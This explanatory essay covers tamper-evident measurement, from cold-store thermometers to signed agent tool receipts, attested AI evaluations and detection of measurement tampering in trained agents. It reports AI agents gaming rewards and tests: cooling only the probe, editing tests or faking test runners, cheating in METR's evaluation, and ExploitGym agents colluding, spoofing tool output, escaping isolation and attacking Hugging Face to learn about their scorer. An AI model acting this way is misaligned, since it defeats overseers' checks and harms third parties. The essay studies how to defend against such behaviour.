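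Inspections also have to be unannounced. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows it to carry out part of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Even an unannounced visit achieves little if whoever staged the scene can remove the evidence before the inspector sees it. A receptionist can easily delay an inspector for ten minutes, and the wholesaler needs two to remove the ice.

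The inspector should therefore check something that changes slowly. Food that has warmed to 8 °C won't cool to 4 °C during ten minutes at reception, so measuring the temperature in the middle of a few boxes with a thermometer gives better evidence than looking at the probe. When someone has staged an event, the inspector should come later. A visit a week after the contractor's photograph can establish whether the new pump is still there.

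Between visits, the buyer can try to keep people away from the sensor. This failed in Xi'an because an official with a reason to lower the readings had obtained a key. A lock helps only if the person with the key gains nothing from a false reading. The wholesaler owns the cold store, so the buyer could put the probe in a locked cage and keep the key. The cage has to let air through, so the wholesaler can still cool the probe from outside, but he needs more ice and has less control over the temperature.

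Someone might also move the probe or tamper with its bracket. Shih, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Laser Speckle Photography for Surface Tampering Detection*, lit a wall with a laser, which produces a grainy pattern that depends on the fine structure of the surface. They photographed the wall before and after someone gently touched it. Comparing the laser photographs showed where the person had touched the wall, while ordinary photographs showed no difference. An inspector could use this method to check whether anyone had touched a bracket between visits, but it would not reveal nearby ice that never touched anything.

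### Choosing by what a false record is worth

A builder can choose among these measures by working out what staging would earn:

1. Estimate what a false record would be worth to the person best placed to stage it, including any other payments that depend on the same reading.
2. Find the cheapest staging that would work at present. Estimate its cost, its chance of success, the chance of being caught and the penalty.
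3. Test each measure against that staging, on the assumption that the stager knows about it. Leave out any measure that wouldn't reduce his average gain.
4. Add the cheapest measure or combination that turns the gain into a loss. Then return to step 2, since the stager will now look for another method.
5. Stop when no staging pays. If that would cost more than the contract is worth, reduce the payout or have someone examine the goods before paying.

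In the cold store, the contract pays €20,000. Suppose the ice costs €20 and works 90% of the time, the wholesaler has a 1% chance of being caught, and being caught costs him €100,000. The formula from the Paris calculation then gives his average gain:

| Measures | Chance of success | Chance of being caught | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed thermometer | 90% | 1% | €16,980 |
| Two more beside it | 90% | 1% | €16,980 |
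| Three thermometers hidden in the pallets | 10.4% | 1% | €1,057 |
| Visits on 5% of nights | 90% | 6% | €11,980 |
| Hidden thermometers and visits | 10.4% | 6% | −€3,943 |

The hidden thermometers reduce his chance of payment but barely change his chance of a penalty, because a warm pallet doesn't prove that anyone used ice. The visits do the opposite. Neither is enough alone, but together they make this staging unprofitable. (A visit would also stop the payment, which the table ignores, so it slightly overstates his gain.)

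If a visit costs €200, visits on 5% of nights cost an average of €10 a night. Without the hidden thermometers, the buyer would need visits on about 17% of nights, which would cost about €34 a night.

If the contract paid €2 million, a 10.4% chance of success would be worth about €208,000 to the wholesaler, more than twice the penalty. If he kept the payment even when caught, no number of visits would deter him. In that case, the buyer should pay only after someone has put a thermometer into the food.

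## Signed records of what an AI agent did

Suppose the buyer hands the morning check to an AI agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do and acts through tools such as an email search or a signature checker. At 06:05 the agent reports that it has checked all 61 signatures and found them valid. The buyer can't tell from this report whether the agent called the signature checker or the model wrote the report without calling any tool.

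A receipt is a signed record that a particular action or tool call took place. How much it proves depends on who holds the signing key.

### A receipt for every tool call

A language model can't run a tool itself. It writes a request, and ordinary software around it, called the runtime, carries out the request and hands back the result. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, has the runtime write a receipt each time, using a key that the model never sees. For the buyer's signature check, the receipt would contain:

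| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique label for this call | The agent cites it as evidence |
| Tool name | Signature checker | Identifies the tool that ran |
| Input hash | Hash of the request and its 61 readings | Ties the call to these readings |
| Output hash | Hash of the tool's complete output | Ties the call to this result |
| Result count | 61 | For comparison with numbers in the report |
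| Facts | Highest reading 4.1 °C, for example | For comparison with other claims in the report |
| Time and duration | 06:04, 150 milliseconds | Places the call in the day's history |
| Code | A value computed with the secret key | Exposes forged or altered receipts |

The model gets the tool's output and a receipt identifier, and must cite an identifier for each claim based on a tool's output. A program then looks up the cited receipts. If a cited receipt doesn't exist, the model invented the call. If the model's report gives 61 valid signatures and the receipt records 55, the report is wrong. A claim that the tool found nothing passes only if the receipt's result count is zero.

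The model also labels each claim by its source, using categories that Basu adapts from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. "The highest reading was 4.1 °C" is direct tool output, while "the cooling unit seems to be working" is an inference. A model could deliberately mislabel its inferences, but it couldn't produce a receipt for a call that never happened.

Basu writes that changing the result count invalidates the code, but the printed formula covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a result count from 55 to 61 without invalidating the code. A checker would notice only by recounting the results in the original output. A builder should compute the code over every field.

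To test the method, Basu inserted errors into 1,200 agent responses in four languages, 200 for each kind of error, and added 600 responses without errors:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
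| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The check added about 12 milliseconds to each response and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average 87.2%, and the two figures should match because each kind had the same number of cases. The 94.2% rate for invented calls is also odd, because every invented call cited an identifier that didn't exist, and a lookup should catch all of those. The results support the idea, but a builder shouldn't plan around the exact rates, especially as real agents may make subtler mistakes than the inserted ones.

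Claims in the highest trust category were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the errors occurred because the tool had returned wrong data, much as a probe with ice next to it gives a misleading temperature.

### Who can check the code

The code that Basu calls a signature is an HMAC, a hash that the runtime computes from the data and a secret key. Checking the code means recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one.

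This is fine if the buyer runs the agent, because the buyer trusts their own runtime and only wants to know whether the model made something up. It doesn't work if the wholesaler runs the agent and sends the buyer its receipts. The buyer needs the key to check the receipts, but once both parties have the key, either could have written them, so a court couldn't tell whose version was genuine.

Replacing the HMAC with a digital signature would let the buyer and the court check receipts without being able to forge them. But the wholesaler's runtime would still hold the private key, so the wholesaler could sign receipts for calls that never happened.

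### Receipts from the other side

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the key to the service that the agent calls, such as a bank or a repair firm's booking system. The protocol, called Sello, has five steps:

1. The agent's owner gives it an access token containing the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so nobody can substitute another key.
2. The agent calls the service and presents the token.
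3. The service carries out or refuses the action, then records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
4. It encrypts this record for the owner, signs it with its own private key and publishes it in a public log. Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log, so its operator can't quietly rewrite it.
5. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

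If someone steals a service's key, the owner relies on the time when the log added each receipt, because the thief can backdate the time inside a receipt but not the log's entry.

On a laptop, a service takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and the owner takes about 0.28 milliseconds to check one, not counting the time to publish the receipt over the network. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle to adoption. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

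| What happens | Operator's runtime signs | Receiving service signs |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a call | Exposed | Exposed |
| The operator invents a call | Not exposed | Exposed, unless the service helps |
| The operator hides a call | Possible by deleting the receipt | Difficult once the service has published it |
| The service returns false data | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| The operator and the service collude | Not exposed | Exposed only if other services' records contradict them |

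The wholesaler can cheat alone with runtime receipts, but Sello would require him to find an accomplice. A repair firm that depends on his business might be willing. Figuera answers that a real repair order would probably also leave receipts at other services, such as a bank and a parts supplier. Checking for those receipts makes collusion harder but doesn't rule it out.

Missing receipts are harder to deal with. If an agent acts only through services that don't sign receipts, its log will be empty, just as if it had done nothing. A log could also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. Publishing receipts in several logs helps with such omissions. A signed running count, like thermometer 0417's, would reveal gaps in one service's receipts, but it wouldn't reveal actions taken through a service that never issued any.

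An agent also does much of its work on its own computer, where no outside party receives anything. The owner has to rely on the runtime or attestation for those actions.

### Attesting a test score

Developers often test their own AI models and publish the scores. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because the developer keeps the model secret and the auditor may want to keep the questions secret so that nobody trains a model on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test in a processor's trusted execution environment.

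The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The protected program runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking four things:

Hash(model), Hash(test program), Hash(questions) → score

When a user later sends the model a question, the environment can attest that the answer came from the model with that hash. This prevents the developer from testing a careful model and then selling access to a different one.

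The researchers tried this on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had to compress it, because their protected environment had limited memory and couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU):

| | Attested run, compressed model | Same number of processor cores without protection, compressed model | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
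| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The attested run costs about 48 times as much as a run on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times, but that is for the unprotected processor. They expect GPUs that support attestation to bring the cost of an attested run down to about five times.

A genuine score can still mislead. The environment can attest that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and here their scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. The compressed model's own score also varied across three computers, at 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, which the researchers attributed to randomness in how it picks its words. A developer who repeated the test and published only the best run would have a valid attestation for it, so the auditor should fix the number of runs beforehand.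 A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's engine software did.

Other designs attest everyday use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model once at start-up and signs each answer together with its inputs. If the verifier is not allowed to see some inputs, such as a company's private database, their owner publishes a commitment to them, and the verifier compares the attested hash with that commitment.

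*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest that an agent's answer passed through a guardrail, a program that looks for unsafe or false content. In simulated attacks, users detected every change to the guardrail's code, the answer or the attestation. Running inside the protected environment made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The protected computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical one that could run the agent without protection.

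One of the two guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, so an unsafe answer can easily come with a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the guardrail's public code and look for wordings that get past it. The researchers warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

### A coding agent's signed test run

The buyer asks a coding agent to write the program that accepts or rejects a night's readings. The program should reject any night with a reading above 5 °C. The buyer supplies two tests: the program must accept 61 readings of 4 °C and reject 61 readings of 6 °C.

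The agent writes a program that looks at the average instead of the highest reading. It passes both tests, and the runtime signs a receipt for the test command and its output, "2 passed". The receipt is accurate. But if 12 readings during the night are 8 °C and the other 49 are 4 °C, the average is

(12 × 8 + 49 × 4) / 61 = 4.8 °C

and the program accepts food that spent about two hours in a room at 8 °C. The tests were inadequate.

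Suppose the buyer adds that night as a third test. The agent could correct the program, but it could also change the expected answer to "accept", mark the test to be skipped, or replace the software that runs the tests with a script that prints "3 passed". The runtime would sign the same receipt in each case, because the receipt covers the command and its output but not the files the command used.

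To show that nobody tampered with the tests, the signed record has to cover more:

| Also sign | What this exposes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the program under test | Testing one version and delivering another |
| Hash of every test file and its data | Edited or deleted tests |
| Hash of the environment: test software, libraries and settings | A fake test runner, or settings that leave out difficult tests |
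| The result of each test, including skipped ones | A total that hides skipped tests |
| A running count of test runs | Repeating the tests until they pass by luck |

The last row matters when results vary. A faulty program that passes by chance 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The hashes are useful only if the buyer has something to compare them with, so the buyer should hash the test files and the environment before the agent starts work. The buyer can keep some tests hidden from the agent by publishing only their hash and revealing the files later.

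The agent also must not control the computer that computes the hashes. The easiest way to ensure this is to use a separate machine that takes only the finished program from the agent, adds the buyer's own copies of the tests and the environment, runs everything and signs the result. If others need to rely on the result without trusting the buyer, the machine can use Schnabl and colleagues' method, with the program in place of the AI model.

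The program runs after the machine has hashed the files, so it can still tamper with the test. If it shares memory with the test software, it can change the expected answers during the run or end the run early with a signal for success. The program therefore needs its own sandbox, an isolated area from which it can return only its answers, and the test software should compare those answers with the expected ones outside the sandbox. Schnabl and colleagues similarly use a sandbox to stop malicious test code or a malicious model from interfering with the attestation.

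The buyer then knows that this exact program passed these exact tests. If the buyer had never thought of the third test, the faulty program would still have passed, with every hash correct. If each of a night's 61 readings can be anything from 0.0 to 9.9 °C in steps of a tenth, there are 100⁶¹ possible nights, and the original tests covered two of them. The buyer can look for weak tests by deliberately adding errors to a correct program, such as replacing the highest reading with the average, and checking whether any test fails. But this finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for.

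A mathematical proof can cover every possible case. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that agents attach to an action a proof that it obeys a rule written in formal logic. The method turns each rule into a number that is zero if the rule holds and positive if it doesn't. For example, "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)². The method adds two rules' numbers to express "both rules hold" and multiplies them to express "at least one holds".

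If an agent pays the wholesaler, the rule might be that the amount *p* is €20,000 and the account *r* is the account *k* in the contract. This becomes

(*p* − 20,000)² + (*r* − *k*)²

and the certificate proves that the result is zero. As Gabbay points out, it doesn't prove that the rule is the right one. This rule doesn't mention the food, so a payment for a warm delivery satisfies it too. Likewise, if the buyer had specified the average by mistake, the agent could prove that its program was correct for every possible night.

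### Agents that act in the physical world

A proof that an agent computed something correctly also does not verify the inputs. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent that runs a tiny neural network and records its progress on a public test blockchain. At each step, the agent supplies a proof that the registered network correctly calculated its new state from the old state and an input. A registered oracle signs the input and the step number, and the blockchain program checks that the proof used that oracle's key.

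In one run, the blockchain accepted 168 steps in a row. In a separate test, it rejected a proof that used another oracle's key. Suzuki states that the design doesn't prove that the input is "truthful or benign". If the oracle passed on the temperature next to a block of ice, the agent would prove that it had processed the number correctly, even though the number was misleading.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) considers how information about an agent's physical work reaches the contract that pays for it. If an agent controls a robot that delivers a parcel or repairs equipment, someone must attest that the agent finished the job. Xu calls the question of who can do this "The Oracle Problem 2.0". Xu argues that present oracles rely on data feeds run by people or on trusted third parties, and that this fails when one agent hires another, because the party checking the work may also be an automated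 system without legal recourse. Xu calls for new kinds of oracle but doesn't design one.

Having the customer sign for the work, as Figuera's services do, would stop the robot's agent from inventing a repair. But a customer who has to pay after signing has a reason not to sign. Someone else would then have to decide for the contract whether the repair took place, and that person could be wrong or take a bribe.

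The contractor who photographed a new pump and then put the old one back posed much the same problem without any AI. The penalty may differ, though. Xu argues that nobody can meaningfully fine or imprison an agent, and suggests that agents could deposit money that they lose if they cause damage. A cheating agent could then lose no more than its deposit.

Suppose a repair pays $500, and staging it costs $10, works 90% of the time and has a 5% chance of discovery. By the formula from the Paris bets, a deposit *F* makes staging unprofitable only if

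0.9 × 500 < 10 + 0.05 × *F*

so the agent would have to deposit more than $8,800 to do a $500 job. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50%, $880 would be enough.

Xu recommends holding the people who create or operate agents liable at first, and moving towards insurance and deposits later. As long as a solvent person or company is liable, the customer can sue them as they would a contractor, and the deposit can be smaller.

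## Rewarding an AI agent on a signed measurement

The wholesaler now has an AI agent run the cold store. The agent controls the cooling unit, the fans and the flaps that direct the cold air. Its developer trains it by reinforcement learning. The agent tries different ways of running the store, a program turns each night's result into a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Thermometer 0417 is an obvious source for that number because it signs its readings, and using them means nobody has to check the food overnight.

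An agent can learn to stage a reading through training without having to think of a method or be willing to cheat, as a person would. If it happens to blow cold air at the probe one night and the reward goes up, training makes it more likely to do so again, even if it doesn't know what a thermometer is. A developer can also let the agent try thousands of variations in a simulated store before it runs a real one.

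The result is measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving it. The agent might change the record by editing readings, deleting them or replacing the program that produces them. Signatures, running counts and attestation hinder all of this, as long as the agent can't get at the key or the chip. The agent might instead change the air around the probe at the back wall. By the information argument, no signature on the readings can expose that. It is also the easier method for an agent whose job is to move cold air around a room.

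### Forty kilowatt-hours or one

Say the agent earns 10 if every signed reading of the night is at most 5 °C, and loses 0.1 for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity it uses. Cooling the room takes 40 kWh, and cooling only the air at the probe takes 1 kWh:

| What the agent does | Electricity | Reward without signing | Reward with signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cools the room | 40 kWh | 6 | 6 |
| Cools only the air at the probe | 1 kWh | 9.9 | 9.9 |
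| Cools nothing and edits the readings | 0 kWh | 10 | 0 |

Signing the readings lowers the best reward for cheating from 10 to 9.9.

In a simple model of learning, the remaining difference of 3.9 can quickly make cooling only the probe the agent's usual behavior. Suppose the agent starts by cooling only the probe on 1% of nights and the room on the other 99%, and each round of training multiplies the odds of probe cooling by *e*^(0.1 × 3.9), or about 1.48. After 12 rounds it cools only the probe on 52% of nights, and after 24 rounds on 99%. Real training is noisier, and it can't strengthen an action that the agent never tries.

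To make honest cooling pay, the developer can send an auditor to measure the food on randomly chosen nights. Let *q* be the probability of an audit, and *L* the penalty if the food is warm although the readings are not. Cooling the room still earns 6, while cooling only the probe earns 9.9 − *qL* on average. Honest cooling therefore pays only if

*qL* > 3.9

With *L* at 20, *q* has to be above 0.195, so the auditor has to come about one night in five.

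That figure assumes that the auditor always finds warm food and never condemns cold food. If the auditor detects tampering with probability *d* and wrongly reports it on honest nights with probability *f*, the condition becomes

*q*(*d* − *f*)*L* > 3.9

An auditor who opens only a few boxes might catch 60% of the tampering and wrongly condemn 5% of honest nights. The auditor would then have to audit more than 35% of nights.

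The agent also mustn't be able to tell when an audit is coming. Suppose the auditor comes on 30% of nights, and on half of those the agent detects a car at the gate early enough to cool the room properly. On a night when the agent detects no car, the chance of an audit is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. This is below 19.5%, so the agent gets the most reward by cooling only the probe on those nights.

The threshold also depends on how much an honest agent earns. In a heatwave, cooling the room might take 60 kWh and earn the agent only 4, and the developer would need to audit more than 29.5% of nights. If the cooling unit is too weak to cool the room but can still cool the back wall, an honest agent earns nothing and the threshold rises to 49.5%.

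*L* is only a number in a training program, not a fine, so the developer could make it much larger. With *L* at 200, audits on 2% of nights would be enough on average. But a training run of 100 nights would have a 13% chance of including no audit, and in such a run nothing would discourage the tampering.

The calculation also gives the agent only one way to cheat. An agent that cools the boxes nearest the door as well, where auditors usually start, might use 3 kWh and fail only one audit in ten. With *L* at 20 and audits on 25% of nights, it earns

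9.7 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 20 = 9.2

on average. Cooling only the probe earns 4.9 and cooling the room earns 6, so these audits would train the agent to cheat in a way that the auditor usually misses.

### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They write that many researchers had pointed out similar problems over the previous decade, and that their own contribution is mainly a more precise discussion. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond.

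An AI system controls the many devices in the vault. Its predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search program picks the actions with the best predicted result.

Some of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search might find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe. A camera that signed at the sensor would prevent someone from replacing the video later. It would not help against the fake diamond, because it would film the fake correctly and sign the video.

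Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they want methods that work in the worst case, and a sufficiently sophisticated system might fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the same system that guards it. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases in which using an AI to help design further sensors and experiments would fail.

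Christiano and colleagues would prefer to get the answer from the AI itself. To predict that a disabled camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to account for the disabling somewhere in its calculations. They call such facts latent knowledge. They would train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions from those calculations, such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand.

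In the cold store, the developer might train a reporter on 1,000 nights without tampering. One possible reporter, a "direct translator", looks up the food temperature the predictor calculated. Another, a "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the thermometer. Both give the right answer on all 1,000 nights, so nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. Once the agent cools only the probe, the direct translator reports warm food and the human simulator reports cold food. If the people who labelled the training nights made mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

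The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests asking instead whether the diamond appears on camera "for the normal reason". On ordinary nights in the cold store, the readings are low because the room is cold. If an analyst could find that explanation in the predictor's calculations, they could test whether it still accounted for the low readings on a new night. It wouldn't if the cold air reached only the probe. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* left open whether anyone can reliably tell such causes apart inside a model.

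### Four sets of false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets of texts for studying the vault problem experimentally. Each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements are always right. The untrusted part also contains fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't happen.

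The trusted part corresponds to nights when people ran the cooling unit themselves and know that nobody tampered, and the untrusted part to nights when the agent ran it. A detector may learn from the texts and measurements in both parts, but it doesn't get the true outcomes for the untrusted part.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Hardness, shine and printed description of the contents | An equally hard rock replaces the diamond, and the program overwrites the other two checks |
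| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI in the story forges the website and the records |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three changes to it | Whether the changed text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
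| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Five to ten tests | A program that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Roger and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rate a random real positive above a random fake one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The simplest detector learns only from the trusted examples. Most of the others start with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, and search its internal values for signs of what really happened. One method looks for traces of failed tampering. If an agent tries to fake the readings of three thermometers but succeeds with only two, the readings disagree, and the model's internal values may resemble those it has when all three readings are faked. Another method looks for whatever distinguishes untrusted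 positives from trusted ones, in the hope that the fakes differ most from the trusted positives. A method called PACE first removes from the internal values whatever indicates that all the measurements are positive, so that a detector trained on the remainder can't just repeat the measurements.

All of these need a model that predicts the measurements well. The models' AUROC for individual measurements was 0.97 for the diamonds and 0.92 for the stories, but only 0.84 for the text properties and 0.77 for the programs.

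On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple ones. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how well these four did, writing in one place that no method came close to a detector trained on the true outcomes and in another that four did. On the stories, looking for failed tampering worked best but was far from perfect. Some methods tended to rate the fakes above the real positives. Looking for failed tampering also helped on the text properties.

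No method clearly improved on the simple ones for the dataset of programs, which is the closest to a problem that developers already have. In the earlier example, the agent's program for averaging temperatures was a fake positive of this kind, since it passed both of the buyer's tests. The researchers attribute much of the failure to poor prediction of the measurements. They also suspect that this dataset lacks the traces that a failed attempt would leave.

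The datasets were fixed, so no agent had anything to gain from evading the detectors. An agent in training would.

### Detectors and agents since 2023

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer questions correctly when the text names someone like Alice, and by a faulty rule when it names someone like Bob. They then tested detectors that look for abnormal internal values. Each detector learned what the model's internal values look like on easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions.

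An earlier version of this test used only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. Detection then got no better, and often got much worse, on every dataset but one. This suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising a name rather than faulty reasoning.

Results also varied between models. One method that could use unlabelled test examples had an average AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral 7B but 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks. A developer who switched the cold store to a new model would have to test the detector again, which requires known cases of tampering.

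Newer benchmarks measure how often agents cheat when they have the chance. In *BaitBench* (2026), researchers gave seven frontier agents machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the score without solving the task. They judged that the agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid work lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. Telling an agent to cool the food and not the probe might therefore achieve little. But because the shortcuts were planted and came in only three types, the 57.1% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

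*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work, including mathematical research, office tasks and coding. It combines opportunities to cheat with assignments that are hard to do honestly. Those assignments have the same effect as the heatwave in the cold store, which made honest cooling more expensive and so increased what the agent gained by tampering.

### One model, three scores

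METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found how much cheating can distort a measurement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on what METR (2026) did with the runs in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
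|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts, for instance, left METR without data for several informative long tasks. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

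The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and a signed record of the test would be equally valid for all three. In one of METR's examples, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model didn't change the result afterwards in either case, so a signature on the result would have been valid. Better isolation of the tests and answers would have been more useful.

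METR was somewhat reassured that this misbehaviour was easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. In the audit results, the agent that cools the boxes by the door would also look like an improvement.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

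In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a secret value called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were told to use didn't allow a break-in. An agent that has to cool a room with a unit too weak for it also has an impossible task.

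Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym computed its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that this was the reason the agents gave most often in their reasoning, and that they wanted to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

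The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, so it can't show that rewards for passing such tests caused it. But the agents' various efforts show fairly clearly what signing can and can't do:

| What the agents did | What signing would have changed |
|---|---|
| Computed the flags themselves | A secret key that they couldn't obtain would have prevented this |
| Prepared easier versions of the software they had to break into | The flag would still have been genuine, but a signed hash of the software could have exposed the swap |
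| Made a transcript show one command while another ran | Useful only if the signer was outside the part of the system they had taken over |
| Edited or deleted log files on their own machines | It would have exposed the edits, but these files were not the source of the transcripts |
| Broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer | Nothing |

The flags were HMACs, like the codes on Basu's receipts. When the agents computed a flag using a default value for the secret, it matched a real one, which suggests that nobody had replaced the default. Proper key management would therefore have mattered. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents never managed to load their easier versions of the software.

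The false transcripts are the hardest case for signed receipts. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows that it returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately. The agents had broken out of their isolated environment and replaced part of the system that runs tools. If that part had also signed the receipts, it would have signed the false output. A receipt signed by an outside service would not have had this weakness.

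Wijk and colleagues found false tool output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones. They had to leave much of the searching to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself produced roughly 5% of the activity in the attack.

### What a developer still gains from signing

Signing prevents the agent from editing the readings, which is the easiest and least visible way to cheat. The agent would then have to do something in the room to cheat, and other instruments may record that.

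The cold store already has a useful second instrument, the electricity meter used to calculate the reward. Cooling forty pallets through a warm night takes far more than 1 kWh. The developer could have the meter sign its readings too, and give no reward for a night with implausibly low use. Then, if cooling the room always takes 40 kWh, an agent that cools only the probe, using 1 kWh, has to waste another 39 to make its use look plausible, and its reward is 6, the same as for cooling the room.

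In practice the amount varies with the weather, so the developer needs some margin. If the agent can use as little as 25 kWh without losing its reward, tampering earns 7.5. For honest cooling to be the better choice, the auditor then has to come on more than 7.5% of nights, down from 19.5%. But with this margin, the agent is no longer rewarded for real savings below 25 kWh.

Signed records also help with audits months later. If customers complain in March that food from January was spoiled, the developer can compare January's temperatures with the electricity use, knowing that the agent hasn't rewritten either. The developer can then remove the suspicious nights from the training data and retrain the agent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions,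 escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers could investigate better if agents couldn't alter the evidence, as some did in July.

But by March, training has already strengthened the tampering and customers have eaten the food. A developer can avoid part of this by holding back the reward until someone has measured randomly chosen boxes on delivery. This slows training, but it leaves the agent little to gain from cooling only the air around a single probe. The agent could still let the food warm up early in the night and cool it again before the lorry arrives, so the boxes would need thermometers that record the whole night.
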